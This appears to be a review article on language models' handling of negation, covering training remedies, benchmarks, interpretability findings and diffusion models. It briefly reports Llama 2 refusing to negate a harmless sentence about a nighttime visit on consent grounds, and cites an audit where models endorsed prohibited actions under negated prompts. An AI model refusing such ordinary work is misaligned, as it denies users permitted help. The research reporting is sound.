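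The encoder didn't get better at negation. When the researchers trained it with paraphrases but left them out at test time, accuracy fell to between 60.6% and 63.6%, below that of the model trained without paraphrases. A second model therefore has to paraphrase every negated sentence at prediction time. Tan and Blanco describe the method as doubling the input. On CondaQA, one extra sentence lengthens a passage of about 130 words by much less than that, so most of the extra computation there probably comes from generating the paraphrase.

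The paraphrases are also unreliable. In a sample of 100, only 64% of the better-scoring generator's paraphrases preserved the meaning, and 23% still contained a negation. Another paraphrase turned "The lightning strikes caused no serious permanent damage" into "The lightning strikes caused serious permanent damage". A filter that only checks for negation would accept it. In a medical or legal application, adding such a sentence to the input could be worse than having no paraphrase.

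Rezaei and Blanco found gains on several other benchmarks, but differences between training runs may be just as large. On CommonsenseQA questions without negation, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.72, even though the method leaves those inputs unchanged. On pronoun questions without negation, one version of the method lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.62.

### Predicting the next sentence's polarity

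In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), Rezaei and Blanco returned to doing the extra work during training. They proposed two training tasks that need no human labels because the answers come from consecutive sentences.

In next sentence polarity prediction (NSPP), the model receives one sentence and predicts whether the next contains a negation. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" is followed by "It didn't display any images", so the correct answer is yes.

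The other task is a variant of BERT's next-sentence prediction, in which the model receives two sentences and predicts whether the second really followed the first. BERT's original training used unrelated sentences as wrong answers, whereas this variant uses the real second sentence with its polarity reversed. For example, after a sentence about a blank screen, "It didn't display any images" becomes "It displayed some images", which doesn't fit.

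A rule-based program used each sentence's grammatical structure to add or remove negation. It handled only "not", "n't" and "never", and only when a single cue applied to the main verb. To negate "I went to the store", it replaced "went" with "did not go". It also changed related words, such as "some" to "any" and "already" to "yet". The researchers checked 100 results and found 96 correct. They had first tried generative models, but these repeatedly changed other words to keep the sentence true. Llama 2 refused to negate a sentence about a character who sneaks over to visit another at night, on the grounds that visits require consent.

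The program produced about 6.4 million pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia. Training stopped after 500,000 or a million examples, when the models no longer improved. The table gives accuracy on CondaQA followed by group consistency.

| | No extra training | NSPP | Reversed polarity | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4% / 3.4% | 47.2% / 2.7% | 47.8% / 3.6% | 47.8% / 2.9% |
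| BERT-large | 48.5% / 3.6% | 51.8% / 8.4% | 51.9% / 11.1% | 50.3% / 4.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% / 2.4% | 56.1% / 16.9% | 57.3% / 17.6% | 56.7% / 15.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9% / 29.6% | 67.3% / 33.5% | 68.0% / 34.0% | 68.3% / 34.8% |

The accuracy gains are statistically significant, but several of the scores are still very low. BERT-base's best accuracy is the same as that of a program that always answers "no". A model that receives only the question and the negation cue scores 56.8%. BERT-large remains below that score, and RoBERTa-base roughly matches it.

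Training RoBERTa-large on both tasks worked slightly better than training it on the reversed-polarity task alone, but BERT-large lost much of its gain in consistency when trained on both. Rezaei and Blanco suggested that NSPP, the harder task, interferes with learning the other one.

If the gains come from better handling of negation, they should be larger on passages that contain a negation. This was true of RoBERTa-large. After training on the reversed-polarity task, its accuracy rose by 4.5 points on the original passages and by 1.5 on those with the negation removed. RoBERTa-base gained 7.7 points on the original passages and 15.5 on those with the negation removed, so much of its improvement must come from something other than better handling of negation.

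#### What the tasks require

NSPP can teach a model which situations lead people to deny something. After "The big gate was locked from the outside", for example, a reader may expect that someone couldn't open it. This is related to the idea that people negate what others might believe. But the input may not contain a negation, so NSPP doesn't require a model to interpret one. A model could learn when to expect "not" without learning how "not" changes a sentence's meaning.

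The reversed-polarity task is more direct, since the model has to compare the two sentences. But the program sometimes produces unusual wording, such as "She might have not been sleeping", so a model could learn to spot edited sentences instead of incoherent ones.

To test whether the direction of the edits matters, the researchers trained some models only on added negations and others only on removed ones. When every edit adds a negation, the wrong sentences are the ones with "not", so a model can look for that cue and ignore the first sentence. Training only on added negations raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 9.1 for edits in both directions. RoBERTa-large still gained 2.4 of the 3.1 points it gained with both, so comparing the sentences can't explain most of its gain.

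### More kinds of negation

Tan and Blanco extended NSPP to their full list of 214 cues. Their dataset, NegCue, has about 1.7 million training examples from Wikipedia, divided equally among affixal cues, single words and longer expressions. Half the examples in each part precede a sentence with exactly one cue, and the other half precede an affirmative sentence, from the same article where possible. A check of 500 examples found one wrong label.

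The labels are hard to predict from the text. The simple classifier mentioned earlier was right 57.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For sentences followed by a negation, another simple classifier identified the type of cue 39.6% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

They trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on each part and on the whole dataset, then fine-tuned the models on CondaQA. In a second experiment, they took the six most frequent cues of each type and used the same number of examples for every cue.

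| Cues in NSPP training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | BERT-large, balanced | RoBERTa-large, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.8% | 54.1% | | |
| Affixal | 50.1% | 68.0% | 47.9% | 66.4% |
| Single words | 48.3% | 65.2% | 44.3% | 66.1% |
| Longer expressions | 48.9% | 65.4% | 46.0% | 65.8% |
| All three | 48.6% | 65.3% | | |

Training on affixal cues worked best for both models. Tan and Blanco suggest that models already handle words like "not" fairly well, so they have more to learn from affixes. The affixal part of the dataset is also more varied, while "not" dominates the single-word part.

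The variety of cues seems to explain much of RoBERTa-large's result. When the cues were balanced, the lead of training on affixes over training on single words shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3 (about 20 questions). BERT-large kept a lead of 3.6 points, but balanced training on single words had lowered its score below that of the model with no extra training, and all its scores are close to what it would get by always answering "no".

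Two other results are hard to reconcile with a special benefit from affixes. The full dataset contains every affixal example and is three times as large, yet training on it raised RoBERTa-large only to 65.3%. The affixal training also helped RoBERTa-large most on questions with longer expressions, where it gained 14.8 points, compared with 14.2 on affixal questions and 13.5 on questions with single-word cues. The table gives no measure of how much each accuracy varies between runs, so a difference of two or three points may not be reliable.

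### How much of the gain is about negation?

RoBERTa-large's rise from 54.1% to 68.0% is the largest improvement on CondaQA in any of these studies. To check whether any extra training would have the same effect, Tan and Blanco trained the models on ordinary next-sentence prediction using affirmative examples from NegCue. They kept the settings unchanged and used the same amount of data as for each cue type. They reported that this generic training substantially degraded performance, and concluded that the gains came from learning about negation.

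Their own figures contradict this for RoBERTa-large on CondaQA. Ordinary next-sentence training, which has no task about negation, raised its accuracy from 54.1% to 63.9%. This 9.8-point gain is about 71% of the gain from affixal cues and 88% of the gain from single-word cues.

The control does support the paper's conclusion on CondaQA, where it lowered BERT-large slightly, from 46.8% to 46.0%, while NSPP improved it. On NeQA, a set of 100 negated questions with two options each, the control lowered BERT-large from 70% to 23%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the control made the model systematically wrong rather than just failing to teach it negation. This makes the control a poor baseline for measuring NSPP's benefit there.

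Rezaei and Blanco (2024) had already traced RoBERTa-large's low starting score to the length of fine-tuning. Ravichander and colleagues stopped after ten epochs, or passes through the training data, and got 54.1%. Rezaei and Blanco trained the same model until it stopped improving, which took 18 epochs, and got 64.9%. Tan and Blanco fine-tuned for ten epochs, as Ravichander and colleagues had.

| Extra help for RoBERTa-large | Length of fine-tuning | CondaQA accuracy |
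|---|---|---|
| None | 10 epochs | 54.1% |
| Ordinary next-sentence prediction | 10 epochs | 63.9% |
| None | Until it stopped improving | 64.9% |
| NSPP, single-word cues | 10 epochs | 65.2% |
| Affirmative paraphrases | Until it stopped improving | 67.1% |
| NSPP, "not", "n't" and "never" | Until it stopped improving | 67.3% |
| Reversed polarity | Until it stopped improving | 68.0% |
| NSPP, affixal cues | 10 epochs | 68.0% |

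Affixal NSPP gains 3.1 points over the fully trained model, instead of 13.9, and single-word NSPP gains 0.3. These comparisons are between papers with slightly different settings, and longer fine-tuning might also have improved the NSPP models. Still, most of the 13.9-point gain probably came from learning CondaQA faster rather than using negation better.

A difference in pretraining may explain why RoBERTa benefited so much from the control and BERT didn't. BERT's original training included next-sentence prediction, which trained the vector at the start of the input on a task about the whole text. RoBERTa's training dropped that task, so almost any task with one label for the whole input, including NSPP, might give RoBERTa a better start on CondaQA. This would also fit RoBERTa-base's large gain on passages without negation, but none of these studies tested this explanation directly.

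Affixal NSPP still beat the control by 4.1 points, and some of that gain may be specific to negation. A closer control would use the same sentences as NSPP and change only the question, for example by asking whether the next sentence contains a number. Fine-tuning every version several times, each time until it stops improving, would remove the other main uncertainty.

### Results beyond CondaQA

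The extra training usually improves results on other tests of negation, but often not enough to beat a trivial strategy. The table compares the remedies for BERT-base on the negated inference pairs.

| | RTE | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 78.9% | 56.5% | 39.3% |
| BERT-base, in the BERTNOT study | 65.5% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| BERT-base, in the NSPP study | 52.7% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
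| BERTNOT | 74.5% | 46.0% | 60.9% |
| Definitions | | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| NSPP | 60.7% | 50.9% | 63.8% |
| Reversed polarity | 74.5% | 47.4% | 65.0% |
| NSPP and reversed polarity | 57.8% | 47.4% | 65.1% |

None of these models does better on RTE or SNLI than always choosing the most common label. The reversed-polarity task raised BERT-large by 25.5 points on RTE, the largest gain in that study, but only to 78.9%, the same score as always choosing the most common label. BERT-large may have learned mainly to answer "no entailment" more often. RoBERTa-large was already above that baseline at 84.7%, and the same training raised it to 87.2%. NSPP lowered its score to 81.1%, and both tasks together lowered it to 75.4%.

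Some improvements can't be due to negation. In WSC, the pronoun test, negation never affects the right answer, yet the reversed-polarity task raised RoBERTa-large's score from 0.69 to 0.77. On examples without negation, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

The negated LAMA results are more encouraging. After training on the reversed-polarity task, RoBERTa-large gave the ruled-out answer to only 0.4% of negated Wikidata questions, down from 14.3%, while its accuracy on the original questions stayed at 15.5%. The model had no training on penalised blanks, so the whole-sentence task evidently changed how it fills blanks. Training on both tasks also gave a low error rate, 0.8%, but accuracy on the original questions fell to 3.7%, so the error rate was low partly because the model had lost correct answers to the original questions.

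NegCue's results outside CondaQA vary just as much. On the search test NevIR, affixal NSPP raised BERT-large from 69.7% to 72.0% and RoBERTa-large from 73.8% to 77.4%. Both gains are modest but statistically significant, and they come on top of fine-tuning for the task. On NeQA, BERT-large improved from 70% to 83%, while RoBERTa-large never exceeded 55% on questions with two options.

Training on longer expressions raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy after SNLI fine-tuning from 6.0% to 21.5% on the negated part of MoNLI, the test about flowers and plants. Tan and Blanco describe this as a relative gain of over 200%, but guessing would score 50%. On ScoNe, no version of either encoder reached two-thirds accuracy, which a model would get by ignoring negation.

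### Labelled examples

When a developer knows which use of negation matters, labelled examples work much better. After training on ScoNe's own 6,012 examples, ordinary BERT-large scored between 93.5% and 98.5% on the benchmark's six types of sentence pair. With NSPP beforehand, it scored at least 98% on every type, so NSPP can still help a little when a model has suitable labels. RoBERTa-large already scored 97.5% or above without NSPP.

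A similar approach works for systems that compare sentences. Anschütz and colleagues assembled about 69,000 sentence pairs, half of them paraphrases that a model should score as similar and half negations or other contradictions that it should score as different. Training a sentence encoder mostly on these pairs raised its sensitivity to negation on the DEMETR benchmark from 0.14 to 0.65 and its sensitivity to a word replaced by its opposite from 0.07 to 0.24. Its sensitivity to shuffled words hardly changed.

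A metric that is sensitive to negation can still miss malformed text. The researchers also trained a very small version of BLEURT, and the resulting metric showed a change of 0.93 for negation but only 0.05 for shuffled words. The small version was already poor at detecting swapped words before this training, so the training may not have caused the weakness. Developers grading text with such a metric would still need a separate check for scrambled sentences.

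## Whether models trained by other objectives do better

There is reason to doubt that models trained with other objectives are free of the two faults, ignoring "not" and accepting nonsense, as they should be if masked language modelling is the cause. Most sentences are affirmative, so ignoring "not" raises a model's average prediction error only slightly, whether it is predicting the next word or filling a blank. A left-to-right model learns from every word of a passage instead of 15% of them, but its training doesn't reward truth any more than BERT's does.

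### Nonsense after different kinds of pretraining

Gupta and colleagues compared eleven models on the inference benchmark MNLI. The table shows each model's average agreement after their nine kinds of damage to the input. Chance is 33%, and they count lower agreement as better.

| Model | Pretraining task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked words, next sentence | 67.1% |
| BERT-large | Masked words, next sentence | 69.0% |
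| RoBERTa-base | Masked words | 71.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked words | 73.5% |
| ALBERT-base | Masked words, sentence order | 67.6% |
| SpanBERT-base | Masked stretches of text, next sentence | 67.6% |
| BART-base | Masked text, shuffled sentences | 70.0% |
| ELECTRA-base | Spotting replaced words | 68.8% |
| XLNet-base | Predicting words in a random order | 70.1% |
| ESIM with ELMo | Predicting the next word | 75.8% |
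| ESIM with GloVe | None | 73.5% |

ESIM is an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, using one fixed GloVe vector for each word. It had no language-model pretraining, yet it kept its label as often as RoBERTa-large did. Training on the labelled pairs is therefore enough to cause the fault, even without masked pretraining.

ELECTRA's result is more surprising because its pretraining trains it to detect wrong words. A small second network replaces some words with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA classifies every word as original or replaced. Yet after fine-tuning, it kept 68.8% of its labels when the sentences were ruined. This fits the earlier evidence that a classifier stops using what it learned about malformed text when the task doesn't require it.

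The differences in the table are too small to rank the objectives. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both learned by predicting masked words, and the gap between them (4.6 points) is larger than the gap between BERT-base and either ELECTRA or XLNet. The models also learned from different texts.

### Bigger but no better in 2023

In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave left-to-right models several negation tests built for encoders. One used the 3,360 negated common-sense questions that Jang and colleagues had given RoBERTa, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". Truong's team weighted each model's top predictions by probability and calculated the share that the negation rules out.

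This error stayed below 15% for GPT-Neo models of every size, but larger models made it more often. The smallest, with 125 million weights, did about as well as BERT-base. The error rose sharply when the affirmative sentence came first ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ___"), just as a stray word in front of a question had caused BERT to make errors.

The rise in error with model size is weaker evidence against larger models than it seems, because a smaller model can avoid some errors by not having learned the relevant facts. A model that hasn't learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller is unlikely to predict "painkiller" after "isn't". Larger models have learned more facts, so they have more opportunities to repeat them wrongly after a negation.

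On inference tests with negation, most of the left-to-right models did worse than chance, and only those with instruction training (further training to follow written requests) did better. The models also scored about 50% at telling synonyms from antonyms, compared with 92.5% for BERT-large. But BERT-large was fine-tuned on labelled pairs, while the left-to-right models had only a prompt, so the gap is stronger evidence for the value of labelled examples than for a difference between the two objectives.

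### Size helps newer models

Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, reached a different conclusion about model size. They took pairs of sentences in which the second either follows from the first or contradicts it, and negated the second. For example, if the film *Quay* premiered in New York, "Quay premiered in LA" is false and "Quay didn't premiere in LA" is true. A model that handles negation should be equally accurate on both versions.

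Nine instruction-trained models were tested in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy when the second sentence contained a negation.

| Model | Weights | Fact-checking pairs | Picture-caption pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 12.6% | 8.8% |
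| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Mistral | 12 billion | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| Mistral | 22 billion | 4.4% | 18.8% |
| Mistral | 123 billion | 1.9% | 10.4% |

The largest models lose almost no accuracy on fact-checking pairs, but size helps much less on the captions. Some of the remaining errors on the captions may come from the labels. "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man plays the guitar" only if both sentences are about the same man. Without that assumption, "A man isn't asleep" doesn't follow from "A man plays the guitar".

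Vrabcová and colleagues call the differences between languages insignificant but then report a significant test (p = 0.005). The models had the most trouble with Czech, which the paper links to its flexible word order. It classes Ukrainian word order as equally flexible, but on captions the largest models lost about as much in Ukrainian (10.2%) as in English (10.1%), which counts against this explanation.

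Size also helped, but not reliably, in *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025), which tested whether models could label about 90,000 sentences true or false. About two thirds of the sentences in the full dataset contain a negation. Qwen2.5 scored 47.9% with half a billion weights and 66.9% with 14 billion, but IBM's Granite scored 57.8% with 2 billion weights and 50.3% with 3 billion. Telling the largest Qwen2.5 to watch for negation and distracting words raised its score by 1.7 points.

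They report a much larger gain, from 7.2% to 32.4%, for the smaller Granite model on sentences that combine negation with a distractor. But GPT-2 Large, which did no better than chance overall, got 86.3% of the same kind of sentence right. A bias towards one of the two answers can evidently produce a high score on these sentences, so the prompt may have changed Granite's bias more than its ability to interpret them.

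### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Open questions are harder, because the model has to reject one answer and find another. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* tested this in October 2026 with 105,048 examples built from six existing benchmarks, two each for facts, reasoning and questions about images. Each question had four negated versions, one each with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". Among the questions that a model first answered correctly, the researchers counted how often it repeated its answer under negation, such as "Madrid" for the question above.

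| Model | PopQA, facts | SynthWorlds, reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 59.2% | 65.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 41.9% | 57.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 31.8% | 57.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 44.6% | 75.5% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 56.7% | 67.8% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 43.8% | 69.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 68.4% | 52.0% |
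| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 65.1% | 39.7% |

(The averages for Llama and OLMo leave out the image questions, which those models can't process.)

These error rates are all high. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are recent commercial models, though both companies have released stronger ones. Within the Gemma family, larger models made fewer errors, as in Vrabcová and colleagues' tests.

Some of the errors may occur because the questions are strange. Hardly anyone asks what isn't the capital of Spain, and a model trained to be helpful may treat the "not" as a mistake. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but not that anyone would ask them. Gubelmann and Handschuh's complaint about "Birds cannot ___" applies here too.

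However, oddity alone can't explain which questions the models got wrong. They repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, and failed more often when one of these was the answer they had to avoid.

Ignoring "not" matters more when the word is part of a prohibition. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when prompts used simple negation and 100% of the time when they used compound negation.

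### A signal that later layers override

A repeated answer doesn't mean that the model missed the "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* gave six left-to-right models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", each with one right and one wrong candidate. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured sensitivity. Let Δ be the model's score for the answer that fits the negated prompt minus its score for the answer that fits the affirmative one. A model is sensitive on a pair if

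Δ(negated prompt) > Δ(affirmative prompt)

that is, if "not" moves the scores in the right direction, even by too little to change the winner.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, with late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
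| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

For the last column, the researchers switched off attention from a chosen layer onwards by restricting each head to the current word and a meaningless marker at the start. Accuracy rose by 8 to 21 points. Some attention heads in the middle and later layers therefore make the right answer less likely by promoting words that usually go with the subject, such as "frog" for "amphibian". The gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they report accuracy. Even with that choice, about a third of the answers were wrong.

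They also followed OLMo 2 through its pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply, then recovered and levelled off, although the model was sensitive to "not" from early on. The fall and recovery fit the idea that training rewards negation only weakly, so a network would learn common associations first and learn to override them later. The early sensitivity doesn't fit the idea that a network overlooks "not" until late in training.

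### How the models work out an answer

The two 2026 studies disagree about how a model gets from "not" to its answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* found that models mostly build a representation of the meaning of the whole negated phrase. In Llama 3.1, attention carries "not" to the word it negates within the first few layers. Around layer 14, attention passes on information that favours words fitting the whole phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". The researchers found such words in over 80% of examples, and in just over 30% they found signs that the model was suppressing the idea being negated, such as "gas".

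*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* finds that suppressing the original answer is central to how Gemma 3 handles negation. Some attention heads stop retrieving "Madrid", others signal that the answer should be a city, and some neurons favour a stock alternative such as "Paris", which hardly depends on the answer the model has to avoid. In one important head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. So the correction also occurs when the model fails, but it is too weak.

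Differences between the prompts may explain much of the disagreement. "Not gas" suggests specific alternatives, since most things that aren't gases are solids or liquids, but "not the capital of Spain" suggests none, so a model has little to represent.

Models handle negation much better in translation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* that six open models almost always kept a sentence negative or affirmative when translating between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Four of the six models (two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1) also appear in the table of repeated answers.

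To find out how the models represent negation, Nguyen and colleagues took 150 pairs of sentences that differ only in polarity and averaged the difference between their internal vectors:

d = (1/150) Σ (h_neg − h_pos)

They then added a multiple of d to the vectors of a new affirmative sentence, or subtracted it from those of a negative one, and had the model translate the sentence. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, adding it produced a negative translation in 84–99% of cases, depending on the language, and subtracting it removed the negation in 95–100%. Random directions typically had no effect. A direction taken from English sentences also worked in the other three languages, though less reliably in some models.

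The direction d affects more than the word "not". The models had translated 44 Chinese negatives with words like "unwilling", and subtracting d reversed the meaning of 68% of those translations.

The same models can thus encode negation in a clear, usable form and still answer "Madrid". To translate a sentence, a model has to carry the negation over into another language, but it doesn't have to determine what is true. In encoders, too, the vectors can contain information about "not" that the predicted words don't reflect.

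### Strengthening the correction

If the correction is present but too weak, training could amplify it. The researchers behind *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* propose a method called ALiT. Let z be the model's scores for possible answers to the ordinary question and z_neg its scores for the negated one. The training target is

z + β(z_neg − z)

With β = 1, the target matches the model's current behavior, and a larger β exaggerates the change. The method uses the smallest β that puts another answer ahead of the original one by a set fraction of the original lead.

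Suppose, as an invented example, that "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the ordinary question, and that adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, so Madrid still scores higher. If the fraction is a half, Paris has to lead by half of Madrid's original lead of 4, which is 2. Doubling the changes caused by "not" (β = 2) achieves this, giving Madrid 6 and Paris 8. The more confident the model was in its original answer, the larger the lead that training requires for the other answer. A second term in the loss penalises any change on ordinary questions.

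The researchers trained Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) on one of the fact benchmarks and tested it on the other five. Diversity is the share of answers that differ from the most frequent one.

| Training | Answer changed | Changed answer of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
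| Preference training (DPO) | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

With unlikelihood training, the method behind BERTNOT, over 40% of the new answers were of the wrong type. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to rely on a few stock answers. A test that counts only how often the model avoids the original answer would not detect either fault.

ALiT barely affected general ability: the score on a group of standard tests fell from 78.0% to 77.7%. The size of its benefit is less certain. When the results are split by whether the original answer was also the model's top prediction, ALiT's rates of changed answers are 67.1% and 40.2%. These are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 85.0%, because both are lower.

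### Learning from a denial

All these tests put the "not" in the model's input. A different failure occurs when the negated text is in the training data. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes an effect called Negation Neglect, in which a language model fine-tuned on documents clearly labeled as fictional still learns their main claims as true.

The wording of the label seems to matter. In informal experiments that gabeorosan posted on the forum LessWrong, a plain denial ("The document below is false") had little effect. Naming a known fiction author as the source, or having a credible expert reject the claim, significantly reduced how strongly the model treated the claim as true. The post suggests that these framings are closer to ordinary text.

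One likely reason is that when a ten-word denial precedes a 500-word article, the model lowers its loss mainly by getting better at predicting the article, including its false claims. The denial is part of the context, but it doesn't change the article's words, which the model is trained to predict. A model could therefore interpret the denial correctly when given the document as input and still learn the false claims when trained on it.

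Masked training has the same feature, since it rewards an encoder for restoring the hidden words of a false article whatever the heading says. So an encoder should, in principle, be open to the same effect. But Negation Neglect doesn't address whether BERT can read "A robin is not a ___", and a fix for one problem may not help with the other. ALiT changes how a model answers negated questions, while Penman's remedy, a module that edits the updates made during fine-tuning, changes what the model learns from its training text.

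### Masking on a larger scale

Masked diffusion models are the closest modern relatives of BERT. They generate an answer by starting from a row of placeholders and filling them in over many steps, using the words on both sides. Like BERT, they are trained to minimize the negative log probability of the hidden words, but the share of words hidden varies randomly from none to all, whereas BERT's is fixed at 15%.

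Nobody seems to have published a test of negation in these models. In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) compared how two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and left-to-right models of similar size handle damaged input. They damaged prompts in 32 ways and degrees, using typos, look-alike letters, missing or repeated words, synonyms, and words shuffled in groups of three. Each cell gives accuracy on clean prompts, then the average share of that accuracy lost to the damage.

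| Test | LLaDA (diffusion) | Llama 3 | Dream (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, facts | 18.5% / 31.9% | 54.5% / 40.8% | 22.0% / 34.5% | 40.0% / 33.3% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 62.5% / 30.6% | 46.0% / 47.0% | 19.0% / 37.4% | 82.5% / 31.5% |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 86.0% / 25.2% | 84.0% / 35.4% | 81.5% / 20.4% | 90.0% / 20.0% |

LLaDA lost a smaller share than Llama 3 on all three tests, but Dream had no such advantage over Qwen2.5. Yadav and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on a model's particular weights and isn't a general property of diffusion.

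The Dream comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Dream may have inherited its response to noise from Qwen2.5. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, while LLaDA was trained from scratch with the masked objective. That leaves LLaDA and Llama 3 as the only pair whose objectives differed from the start, and they were also trained on different data.

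In all four models, damage to letters did more harm than damage to words, as it did in sentence encoders. Both kinds of damage harmed the left-to-right models, so training a model to predict the next word does not protect it against typos.

These losses probably overstate the effect of everyday mistakes, because the damage reached 30% of characters or words and covered the instructions and answer options as well as the question. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a cleaner design, which puts typos in the wording of the problem but leaves the instructions and answer markers intact. Deleting content words can also make a mathematics problem impossible to solve, and a reply that pointed this out would count as an error in the accuracy score.

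The diffusion models were also badly overconfident. On TriviaQA, LLaDA was right 18.5% of the time with an average confidence of 99.9%, while Llama 3's average confidence was 83.7%. Under the heaviest damage, the diffusion models' confidence stayed at 93% or more as their accuracy collapsed, whereas the left-to-right models became less confident. The fine-tuned encoders showed a similar problem when they labelled gibberish with near certainty. However, the confidence scores of diffusion and left-to-right models are not fully comparable, because a diffusion model's score is computed by running the model again on its finished answer with the context on both sides of each word visible, which tends to raise the score.

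Yadav and colleagues trained probes that detected damaged words from the models' vectors with over 93% accuracy, and inferred that the problem arises when the model generates its answer. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a probe can detect the odd pieces of a misspelled word even if the vectors don't encode the intended word. The researchers also tried five versions of a method that masks suspicious words in the prompt and has the diffusion model refill them, but none helped.

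### What would isolate the objective

BERT and the models of 2026 differ in size, training text and instruction training as well as in objective, so comparing them can't show what masking contributes. Two 2025 projects come much closer to isolating its effect by training models under matched conditions. One of them, *Seq vs Seq* (2025), released pairs of encoders and left-to-right models with the same data, architecture and training recipe. The encoders were better at classification and search, and the left-to-right models were better at generating text.

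*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that predicting the next word first and masked words afterwards made better encoders than masking alone. According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), that study and *Seq vs Seq* both trained models with up to a billion weights, the first on 100 billion tokens and the second on 1.7 trillion. The 2026 paper also points out that switching objectives doesn't always work. In *Seq vs Seq*, a further 50 billion tokens of training on the opposite objective didn't close the gap between the two kinds of model.

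*Seq vs Seq* used its paired models for a case study of gender bias, but they would suit a test of negation just as well. In the Self-Contained Negation Test Set, the blank comes at the end of the second sentence ("She is happy to ___"), so the test can be run on a left-to-right model with almost no changes. A difference in results between paired models would then come from the training objective or the direction of reading that goes with it.
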